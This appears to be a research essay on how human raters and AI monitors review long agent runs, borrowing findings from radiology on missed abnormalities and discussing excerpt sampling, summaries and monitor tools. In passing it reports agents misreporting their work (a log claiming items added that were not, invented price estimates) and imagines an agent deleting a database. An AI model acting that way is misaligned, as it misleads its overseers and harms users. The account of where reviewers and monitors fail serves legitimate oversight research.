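Clauser, Baltzer and colleagues (2021), in *One view or two views for wide-angle tomosynthesis with synthetic mammography*, had readers assess one view and two views in separate sessions at least three weeks apart. Most of the women had symptoms or a suspicious finding from an earlier examination. Adding a second tomosynthesis view raised the share of malignant growths that readers rated as suspicious from 79.8% to 83.1%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. The second view also doubled the radiation dose and lengthened the average reading from 63 to 75 seconds. Clauser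 and colleagues still preferred two views for women already under investigation, for whom missing a cancer matters more than a longer reading.

*Visibility of screen-detected invasive carcinoma on digital breast tomosynthesis* (Abeyakoon, Evans and colleagues, 2013) reports that four of 254 cancers (1.6%) were visible in only one of the two tomosynthesis views, compared with the 9% to 38% reported for ordinary mammograms. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these cancers had already been diagnosed, but the gap is large.

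The value of another view therefore depends on what it shows that the rater could not already see. The same head-to-foot view can add a lot to a single oblique mammogram but little to a stack of slices.

### Screenshots and page text

AI judges of web agents commonly receive a screenshot of the page, a structured text description of it, or both. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices on runs that experts had labelled. The judge, GPT-4o mini, always received the agent's actions and reasoning, and the researchers varied whether it also received the final page as text or as a screenshot. It had to decide whether the run succeeded and whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress.

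| Final page shown as | Successful runs passed | Passed runs that were successful | Repetitive runs flagged | Repetition flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 73.9% | 60.7% | 59.1% | 78.1% |
| Text | 86.1% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 78.6% |
| Screenshot | 78.3% | 64.5% | 18.5% | 92.3% |
| Both | 81.7% | 62.1% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Either rendering helped the judge recognise success, but having both was no better than having one. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. The difference for success is too small to show this. F1, which combines the first two columns, was 70.6 with both renderings and 70.8 with the screenshot alone.

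The figures for repetition are more striking. The judge caught 59% of repetitive runs without the page and only 17% with both renderings. Part of this drop seems to come from a stricter threshold, because the judge raised fewer flags and a larger share of them were right. An ideal rater could ignore an unhelpful view, so any real loss reflects how this small 2024 model used its evidence, and newer models may do better.

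The two renderings overlap heavily, since both show the same page at the same moment. They differ when layout matters. In one run, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a shop's page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted this claim. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark for risky behaviour by agents that operate computers, similarly found that screenshots made little difference to most judgements, except in office software and account management, where the judge needed to see a complex interface or check where the agent meant to click and type.

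Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found much the same on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. When a judge already had three screenshots, adding page text changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point for both models tested. Adding screenshots from other moments helped considerably more. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy rose from 83.8% with only the final screen to 90.8% with 48 screens spread over the run. Other models gained less, and one gained only about two points.

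Adding screenshots may not help if each one becomes harder to read. When Wang and colleagues held the total number of pixels constant, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192. Some changes also never appear on the screen. They accounted for seven of the 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini. For such a run, checking the phone's stored data would probably help more than another screenshot.

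### Code that passes its tests

Before asking project maintainers to review agents' code, METR compared tests with review on a smaller scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real programming tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and found that none was ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 changes had passed their tests. Three of those four had inadequate documentation and three had formatting problems, about the same proportions as among the changes that failed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But in this sample the test result gave almost no information about documentation or formatting, which a reviewer could see by reading the code.

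In its later study with project maintainers, METR told the reviewers that the code had passed automated tests, because their usual checks were unavailable. Maintainers who know this may look less hard for bugs, so the result measures what review adds to a passing test rather than review on its own. METR did hide whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Tests can also make correct work look wrong, much as overlapping tissue can look like a tumour. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Lù and colleagues found that the official automated checks for web agents passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence naming it. The problem was much smaller in METR's later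 study, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

Some newer benchmarks build the reviewer's view into the grading. In FrontierCode, open-source maintainers help set the standards for each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, code scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Cognition, which developed FrontierCode and also sells a coding agent, says the work takes 40 hours per task, so adding this kind of view takes far more time than a second mammogram.

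When people review only the code that passes its tests, they can catch more faults but cannot recover sound code that the tests rejected. In mammography, the second view helped readers both find more cancers and raise fewer false alarms because they had it for every woman, including those whose first view looked suspicious. To get both benefits, an evaluator would also have to send failed outputs to review, or at least a random sample of them.

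## Choosing which excerpts of a long output to show

Extra excerpts can help a rater, as the additional screenshots from phone agents did, but raters rarely have time to see them all. The simplest way to choose excerpts is at random. In the 400-step run, the rater opens four of 40 windows, so each window has a 10% chance of being opened. If three of the windows each contain a separate fault, the rater has a 28% chance of opening at least one of those three. But some faults are visible only when the rater compares two windows, as when the parcel's weight was in pounds in one and kilograms in the other. The chance of opening both is 4/40 × 3/39, or 0.8%.

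### A few windows from many runs, or a few whole runs

Evaluators usually have many runs to check, so they must also decide whether to read a little of many runs or all of a few. Suppose that ten of 200 runs are faulty and the raters can read 800 windows in total. They could read four random windows from every run, or all 40 windows from each of 20 random runs. The table shows how many of the ten faulty runs would, on average, have their fault in the windows the raters read.

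| Where the fault shows | Four windows from each of 200 runs | 20 whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| In one window | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| In any of three windows | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| In any of ten windows | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Only in two windows together | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Reading whole runs and spreading the windows across runs do equally well on single-window faults, and each has about a one-in-three chance of including none. Reading whole runs includes about 13 times as many two-window faults as spreading the windows does. Spreading the windows is much better when a faulty run shows its fault in many places, because almost any sample from that run will then show it.

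Spacing the windows evenly can help further. Suppose an agent makes a mistake and the next ten windows all show its effects. A rater who starts at a random window among the first ten and then opens every tenth window is certain to see one of them. Four windows chosen independently would miss all ten 30% of the time. If the evaluator draws a new starting point for each run, the evenly spaced sample still has a 10% chance of including a fault that appears in only one window.

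Evaluators often don't know which kind of fault to expect, so a mixed plan may be safer. Raters could read two windows from every run, then use the remaining 400 readings to finish the ten most suspicious runs. If a fault shows in ten windows, the first two readings will include it in about four of the ten faulty runs, which raters can then read in full. If nothing looks suspicious, they can finish ten randomly chosen runs, which gives them half the chance of finding a two-window fault that reading 20 whole runs would. The plan works less well if many sound runs also look suspicious.

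### Judging half of a summary

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested random excerpts on machine-written and human-written summaries. Their survey of 162 papers on long summaries had found that 73% included no human evaluation, partly because it takes so long. For the test, they used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging a little over 200 words each. They split every summary into short units, often single clauses. Three annotators marked each unit as faithful to the source or not, and a summary's score was the share of faithful units.

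This already made the annotators more consistent than asking for one rating of the whole summary. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles.

The researchers then scored the summaries using a random half of each annotator's judgements and compared these scores with those from the full set. The summaries came out in nearly the same order. Over many random halves, Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) had a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.89. If there are no ties, about 89% to 94% of pairs kept their order.

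The figure would probably be lower in practice, for two reasons. First, the half-scores came from the same judgements as the full scores, so tau reflects the effect of leaving units out but not the differences a new set of annotators would bring. Second, each annotator had a different random half. Three independent halves together cover about 88% of the units, so the annotators as a group saw most of each summary. Rating fewer units also raised the standard deviation between annotators by 30–40%. When the researchers kept 30% or less of the units from the biomedical summaries, annotators disagreed more than they had when rating whole summaries.

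Judging a random half of a summary's units works well for estimating the share that are wrong. If one summary has eight wrong units out of 40 and another has 16, judging a random 20 from each will rank them correctly roughly 95% of the time. But if one summary has a single wrong unit and the other has none, the annotator will miss the difference half the time. That one unit might reverse the summary's conclusion, and even a full annotation would give the summary 39 out of 40.

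Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may not work for summaries with very few errors, though they found plenty of errors in summaries from the systems of the time. The warning probably matters more for current models, and it certainly matters for an agent that deletes the wrong database in one step of a 400-step run and acts sensibly in the other 399. A random half of the steps would include the deletion only half the time, and the average step quality would be excellent even when it did.

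Isolated excerpts can be slow to judge, apparently because annotators have to learn the story first. In a separate test in the same study, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per unit for the first five units of a summary, compared with 41 seconds per unit overall. Highlighting the relevant passages of the source made these first units quicker to judge but did not raise accuracy, even when the researchers picked the passages by hand. Almost all annotators who later answered a questionnaire said it was necessary to read the entire source.

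The time it takes to get to know each run would also count against spreading windows over many runs. If that takes as long as reading two windows, the time needed to read 800 windows is enough for four windows from each of 133 runs, or for 19 whole runs. For single-window faults, raters would see the fault in 0.67 runs on average by spreading and 0.95 by reading whole runs, so the two methods would no longer tie as they do in the table.

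### Choosing the important moments

Many windows show an agent listing files or waiting for a page to load, which a good agent and a bad one do in much the same way. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that looks for moments when the agent's choice matters most. They designed it for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent often has a *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. This is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then continues as usual. The importance of a situation is

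I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and the worst available action. If a driver can choose between two streets that take equally long, the gap is close to zero. It is larger just before a motorway exit, since missing the exit means a long detour.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm picked the five most important moments from 50 games played by an agent. It showed each moment in a 40-step clip that ended ten steps after the moment, because a single step means little out of context. It also picked moments at least 50 steps apart so that the clips would not overlap.

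The most important moments may all be alike, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already kept, and replaces the old moment only if the new one is more important. This lets less important moments of a different kind stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir asked 40 people to watch clips of two Ms. Pac-Man agents and choose which should play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. In a second study with 48 people, the diverse variant helped most when people compared the two agents closest in skill. For that pair, the odds of a correct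 choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version.

People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had seen enough. For one pair of agents, people chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out.

Later results are more mixed. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what different agents prioritised, such as whether a driving agent prioritised speed or the right-hand lane. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS worked better than random clips in Pac-Man but not in the driving task. Charts of the agent's expected rewards for its actions helped in both. The researchers suspect that behaviour in the driving task varied too little for the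 choice of clips to matter.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with summaries that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from text descriptions of 50 episodes. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. But the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy when they matched summaries to agents, even though people with the written summary were significantly more confident on one of the three questions. Evaluators should probably test raters' accuracy before adopting the format raters prefer.

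The importance formula is hard to apply directly to a 400-step run by a language-model agent, which usually doesn't have a Q-value for each action it could take. An evaluator could instead pick steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, or ask another AI model how much depends on each step. Either method can miss a step that seemed routine. HIGHLIGHTS has a related weakness because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that hasn't learned that an action is dangerous won't give it a low Q-value, so the moment may not count as important.

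The formula also depends heavily on the worst action, even if no sensible agent would consider it. Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 10, 9 and −50 in one situation, and 10, 2 and 1 in another. The original formula gives the first situation an importance of 60 and the second 9. Some later versions use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which gives 1 and 8. This seems more sensible when one action is absurd, but it can give low importance to a situation where two actions are safe and the rest are disastrous.

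### When two agents look alike

If two fairly good agents agree about which moments are most important and do the right thing in them, their highlights will look much the same, even if one agent is much better overall. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) tested this with three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to pick the better agent of a pair. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, possibly because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

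Amitai and Amir choose excerpts that show where two agents would act differently. One agent plays, and at every step a program checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the other agent plays on from that point for a few steps, and the program then returns to where they disagreed. The most important disagreements lead to positions of very different value, according to both agents' estimates. The agents then swap roles, because the agent that is playing determines which situations come up.

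Among 74 participants, those who saw these disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings. Another 45 people judged the habits of driving agents, such as which one kept a greater distance from other cars. Seeing disagreements led to significantly better judgments for only one of the two pairs, largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane.

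This method would suit a developer who wants to compare two versions of an agent on the same task. It is less useful for finding faults that both versions share, since they would make the same mistake without disagreeing. The program must also be able to return to the exact situation at each fork, which is easy in a game but difficult if the agent has just changed a live website.

### Estimating how common faults are

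Excerpts that help raters find faults can mislead them about how often those faults occur. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 ways of choosing clips of three Frogger agents. No method gave the 77 participants included in the analysis an accurate picture of every agent. Showing only the worst moments could make all the agents seem to fail equally, and showing only the best moments was also misleading. A mixture of common and rare situations worked better, but a mixture of six kinds of moment worked badly, perhaps because half of the clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure what to do. Excerpts that opposing AI debaters select to support their cases could mislead raters similarly.

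An evaluator who knows how likely each window was to be sampled can correct the estimate with a simple calculation. Suppose another set of 200 runs has 8,000 windows. In 800 risky windows, the agent does something that is hard to undo, and 40 of these contain a fault. Of the 7,200 ordinary windows, 36 contain a fault. The true total is 76 faulty windows, or just under 1%.

The raters read a random 400 of the risky windows and a random 400 of the ordinary ones. On average they find 22 faults, 20 in the risky group and two in the ordinary group. They would find about eight if they chose all 800 windows at random. But 22 in 800 is a fault rate of 2.75%, almost three times the true rate.

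*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the estimate by counting each fault as one divided by its window's chance of selection. Each risky window had one chance in two, so a fault found there counts as two. Each ordinary window had one chance in 18, so a fault found there counts as 18. The estimate is then 20 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 76 on average, which is correct. This works because a window with selection chance π gets a weight of 1/π when sampled and 0 otherwise, so its average weight is one.

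An estimate from a single sample may still be far from the true value. In this example the standard error is about 25 windows, nearly the same as for 800 windows chosen at random. The raters find almost three times as many faults and estimate how common they are with about the same precision. If most of the faults had been in ordinary windows, reading so many risky ones would have made the estimate less precise.

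Weighting cannot help with windows that had no chance of selection. HIGHLIGHTS always keeps the moments with the highest scores, so an evaluator who sees only its clips can't be certain about faults elsewhere. Setting aside some of the reading time for randomly chosen windows fixes this. Weighting also requires a record of each window's chance of selection, which is impossible to produce if a rater browses the run and stops at whatever looks odd. Weighting does not correct for faults that raters overlook, which requires a full review of some runs.

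Counting faulty runs takes an extra step, because a run with ten faulty windows is much more likely to turn up in a sample than a run with one. With four random windows per run, the chances are 70% and 10%. If the raters read the rest of every run in which they find a fault, they can count its faulty windows and weight the run by one divided by its chance of turning up. The weight is about 1.4 for the run with ten faulty windows and 10 for the run with one. If a fault is visible only when two particular windows are read together, the weight is 130. An estimate that jumps from 0 to 130 when a rater finds one fault is of little use, even though it is correct on average, so it is better to read whole runs for such faults.

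### Judging a clip without the rest

A rater who sees only one excerpt must decide how to judge something unfinished. Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from short clips assumes that people compare the reward earned within each clip, called its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider where the clip starts and where it leads. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower partial return, but most people would probably prefer it.

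Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If V is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given position, and actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)].

Suppose a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses one point per step. It starts ten steps away, so V is 40. In one clip it moves two steps closer, where V is 42, and in another it moves two steps away, where V is 38. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second.

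To see which model fits people better, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game of this kind and collected 1,812 choices that 50 of them made between clips. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it had started. Regret also predicted their choices better overall than partial return did.

The regret model assumes that viewers can recognise the best decision, which may be unrealistic for a difficult programming task. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead adds the reward in the clip to the value the viewer expects from its final position, though this expectation can be wrong. *SP3O* (2026) suggests that viewers predict what the agent shown will do next, rather than what an ideal agent would. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*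 (2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished reasoning by language models.

In all of these accounts, viewers who judge a clip also predict or assume something about the part they haven't seen. Two raters might agree that window 17 contains a mistake, yet only one passes the run, because they expect the agent to notice and fix it. Reading window 17 more carefully would not settle their disagreement.

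Clearer instructions might help raters apply the intended standard to an excerpt. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people taught to judge clips by either partial return or regret moved closer to the standard they had learned. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only in some of the cases tested. Training in partial return carried over when people judged clips from a different game, perhaps because partial return is easier to calculate. Training in regret made no significant difference in the new game.

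For an agent run, it is probably best to ask raters separately whether the window contains a mistake and whether the run is likely to succeed. The evaluator can also show the final window, so that raters have some evidence of how the run ended and need to guess less. This uses one of the four readings. A rater who knows that a run failed may also judge its earlier steps too harshly, so it makes sense to collect the verdict on the earlier window first.

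## Faults that are in view but go unnoticed

Raters may miss a fault even when they are shown the part of the output that contains it. Radiology researchers study such misses by tracking radiologists' eyes. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine had radiologists search chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers grouped the missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked near them.

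| Type of miss | What the reader did | Share of misses | Similar miss in an agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never looked near the nodule | About 30% | The rater never reads the command that deletes a folder |
| Recognition error | Looked for less than 0.6 seconds | About 25% | The rater skims past the command |
| Decision error | Looked for longer | About 45% | The rater reads the command and assumes the folder was temporary |

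Decision errors were the largest group, which seems to conflict with Brady's figure that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures to spot something visible. Part of the difference may come from how errors are classified. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, point out that hospitals do not track readers' eyes in routine work, so an abnormality missing from a report usually counts as a failure of perception. Some of those readers may have seen the abnormality and dismissed it. Agent reviews have the same problem, because "no fault found" doesn't show whether the rater read the faulty step.

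Each type of miss needs a different remedy. A tool that shows raters which parts of a run they haven't opened could prevent search errors but would do little about the other two types. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* makes the same point about showing radiologists where they have looked.

Another way to reduce search errors is to show an image one segment at a time, which improved accuracy in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*. But in an older experiment that Waite and colleagues describe, readers who saw chest X-rays in six separate pieces raised more false alarms than those who saw the whole film, perhaps because they lost the overall impression. Similarly, a rater who reads isolated windows might flag a deletion because they didn't see the user ask for it earlier. Covering more of the image may not be enough, since students who learned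 to inspect X-rays in a fixed order looked at more of each image but interpreted the images no better.

The best remedy for recognition errors may depend on whether people miss the same faults every time. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but miss some faint ones consistently. If a rater misses each obvious fault 20% of the time at random, a second independent look reduces the misses to 4%. If the rater always misses the same fifth of the faults, a second look changes nothing. Drawing attention to the kinds of step that people overlook may then work better, for example by highlighting every command that deletes a file or sends a payment.

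More time is less likely to prevent a decision error, since the rater has already looked at the fault for a while. A rater who assumed that the deleted folder was temporary needs to know what was in it, or a clearer rule about which deletions count as faults. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, report that readers tend to look longer at places they judge wrongly, whether they miss an abnormality or raise a false alarm. A review tool could therefore send raters back to windows where they spent a long time but reported nothing.

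The line between recognition and decision errors is less clear than it looks in the table. Researchers have used cut-offs from half a second to a full second. Williams and Drew describe a study of thousands of laboratory searches in which the data supported a cut-off about a quarter as long as the usual one. The data also gave little reason to think there were two distinct kinds of error. People seemed to gather evidence gradually until they had enough to decide. Experts also need less time than trainees, so a half-second look could mean different things for the two groups.

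### Searching a stack of images

Kundel and Nodine's readers could see the whole X-ray at once, but a radiologist reading a chest CT scan may have to scroll through 1,000 images of thin slices. Williams and Drew cite an estimate that a nodule 4 to 10 millimetres wide takes up at most 0.01% of the scan. The nodule appears in only a few slices, so it is off the screen for most of the reading time, much like a single faulty step in an agent's log.

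In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, 13 radiologists read 40 lung scans to which the researchers had added 157 artificial nodules. The researchers counted lung tissue as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, or about 3 centimetres, of a point where the reader looked. By this measure, readers searched an average of 26.7% of the lung. Waite and colleagues compare this with the 69% covered in an earlier study by Drew and colleagues, and suggest that the two teams may have assumed different sizes for the area a person can take in without moving their eyes.

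The assumed size of the circle can change the result a great deal. A circle 5 degrees across, a common choice in studies of flat images, has four times the area of the 2.5-degree circle that *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* uses for CT. With the smaller circle, coverage falls and some recognition errors become search errors, even though the readers' eyes moved in the same way. Comparing coverage between studies that use different definitions is therefore risky.

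The readers searched only about a quarter of the lung, but the areas they searched contained about 75% of the nodules on average. People can notice a nodule from the corner of an eye and then look straight at it. The readers differed widely, however. The weakest found 47 of the 157 nodules and seems to have looked near 100 of them. On that count, 57 of the misses were search errors and 53 were recognition or decision errors, so pointing out the unsearched areas would have addressed only about half of them.

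Small targets are the hardest to notice in peripheral vision. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images where people found specks resembling calcium more easily in a single image than in a stack of images, while the stack was relatively better for larger masses. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* reports that people searched for small targets more efficiently in 3D, but its images filled much less of the viewer's visual field. Both results make sense if small targets are harder to find mainly when people have to rely on peripheral vision.

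The problem is probably worse with text. Someone scrolling through a log may notice a red error message but probably won't notice a wrong digit in a price. We shouldn't expect a rater who reads a quarter of an agent's log to notice three-quarters of its faults.

### Ways of scrolling

Drew and colleagues found that radiologists scrolled through lung scans in two ways. *Drillers* kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then did the same for another part. *Scanners* searched each slice widely before moving on. Drillers found 60% of the nodules, and scanners found 48%.

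This does not establish that drilling is better, because drillers also read more CT scans in their usual work and may have had more practice. Wolfe, who took part in the study, considers its data inadequate to settle the question (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 2016). Waite and colleagues describe a later experiment in which training in drilling helped junior radiologists more than training in scanning did. But Williams and Drew report no advantage for drillers on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, where readers look for many kinds of abnormality.

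Ba, Shams and colleagues counted how many times each of 20 readers scrolled through a stack of CT images in one direction (*Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, 2020). Readers who made more passes covered more of the liver and found more of the faintest tumours. They also took longer, so the extra time may explain the result. The most experienced reader, with 17 years of practice, made relatively few passes.

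Someone reviewing an agent run could likewise read every step once, or follow one item at a time through the whole run. For example, a rater who followed the price of lodgings from the search result to the final budget would have a good chance of noticing that the travel-planning agent had mistaken the nightly price for the price of two nights. If the possible faults are more varied, following each item separately could take too many passes to be practical.

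### The missed second fault

After finding one abnormality, a reader is more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists called this *satisfaction of search* because they thought that a satisfied reader stopped looking too soon. Wolfe notes that later experiments contradicted this explanation, although stopping early seems to cause some of the misses. Many researchers now prefer the neutral term *subsequent search misses*.

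*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum and Krupinski) tested how adding nodules to chest X-rays affected readers' detection of other abnormalities. The nodules had no measurable effect on accuracy or reading time, but they made readers more reluctant to report the other abnormalities. This looks more like readers applying a stricter threshold for reporting than abandoning their search. The researchers also reanalysed older studies and found the same reluctance, but in those studies accuracy had fallen too.

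Other causes are possible. *Component processes in free-viewing visual search* cites earlier work that attributes most misses of a second target to never looking at it. Williams and Drew describe other laboratory searches in which some people kept looking back at the target they had already found, perhaps because remembering it used up mental capacity they needed to keep searching.

People who expect one kind of target can also miss another. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a lung scan, and only four of 24 radiologists reported it. The radiologists were looking for small white nodules, and the gorilla was large and black. A rater with a list of common coding errors might overlook an agent emailing a customer without permission, so it seems wise to ask raters to report anything unusual as well.

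If a rater only has to pass or reject a run, missing a second fault may not matter. It matters a lot if the first fault is a spelling mistake and the second is a deleted database, or if a developer fixes the first and then treats the run as sound. Asking for a separate verdict on each window might help raters who have become reluctant to report more faults, but it will not help those who stop opening windows.

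### What people miss when they review agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and short summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

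In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. In the attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

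Some of these misses resemble the radiologists' errors. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway, which is close to a decision error. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. The wrong pizza order had a different cause. The participant read and believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

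The second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
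| Explanation with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible sequence can include a step that the agent carried out badly. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

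In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
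| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed exactly as many errors with the new display as with the old one, but were more confident when they missed them. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The checklist also ticked requirements that the agent's record wrongly described as met.

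Twelve participants are too few to show that the display has no effect on accuracy. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in detection rates would be about plus or minus 28 percentage points. The display could therefore have helped or harmed detection considerably without this showing in the results. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes zero. The rise in confidence is large but is based on only 11 missed errors with each display. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

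Outside such studies, people may check much less. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. They relied on plans, test results and quick looks, and tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know well. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code looked fine. More careful reading might not help such a reviewer, who may lack the knowledge to recognise a fault. These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews are weaker evidence about how people oversee a 400-step run.

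### Organising the record for a monitor

A program can make the important steps in an agent's record easier to find by rearranging the record instead of shortening it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides a record into pieces and links each piece to its source. For an agent run, it groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back. For code, it groups conditions, operations and results. It then connects related groups and presents them to an AI monitor. Because the program follows fixed rules and keeps the original text, it avoids one risk of a written summary, that the writer may invent something.

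To test the method, the researchers made three sets of 100 cases. In one set, they deleted 484 requirements from documents describing software projects, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the documents no longer explained. In another, called SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program's behaviour that its existing tests did not detect. The last set, FeedbackTrace, contains real coding sessions cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify which of the agent's decisions the user should check.

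The table gives the averages for eight models on the last two sets.

| | Original material | Reorganised material |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the changed code in SilentSwap (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Explaining what had changed (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace sessions in which the monitor cited relevant evidence | 51% | 56% |

Reorganising the material helped the monitors locate the changes much more than it helped them explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60. In radiologists' terms, the method seems to reduce search errors more than decision errors.

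Long sessions were harder. For three of the models, the average share of FeedbackTrace sessions with relevant evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Reorganising the longest sessions raised their share by about 11 percentage points.

These scores do not measure how often a monitor would flag sound code, because every SilentSwap program contains changes. FeedbackTrace relies on objections that users made, so it leaves out decisions they never noticed. Only five example cases provide evidence that the method helps people as well as AI monitors.

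### What a summary saves and what it leaves out

A written summary saves a rater even more searching, but the rater can then notice only what the summary includes. For example, Anthropic has used *hierarchical summarisation* to monitor how people use its models to operate computers. An AI model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, so a reviewer can look for patterns across far more activity than they could read.

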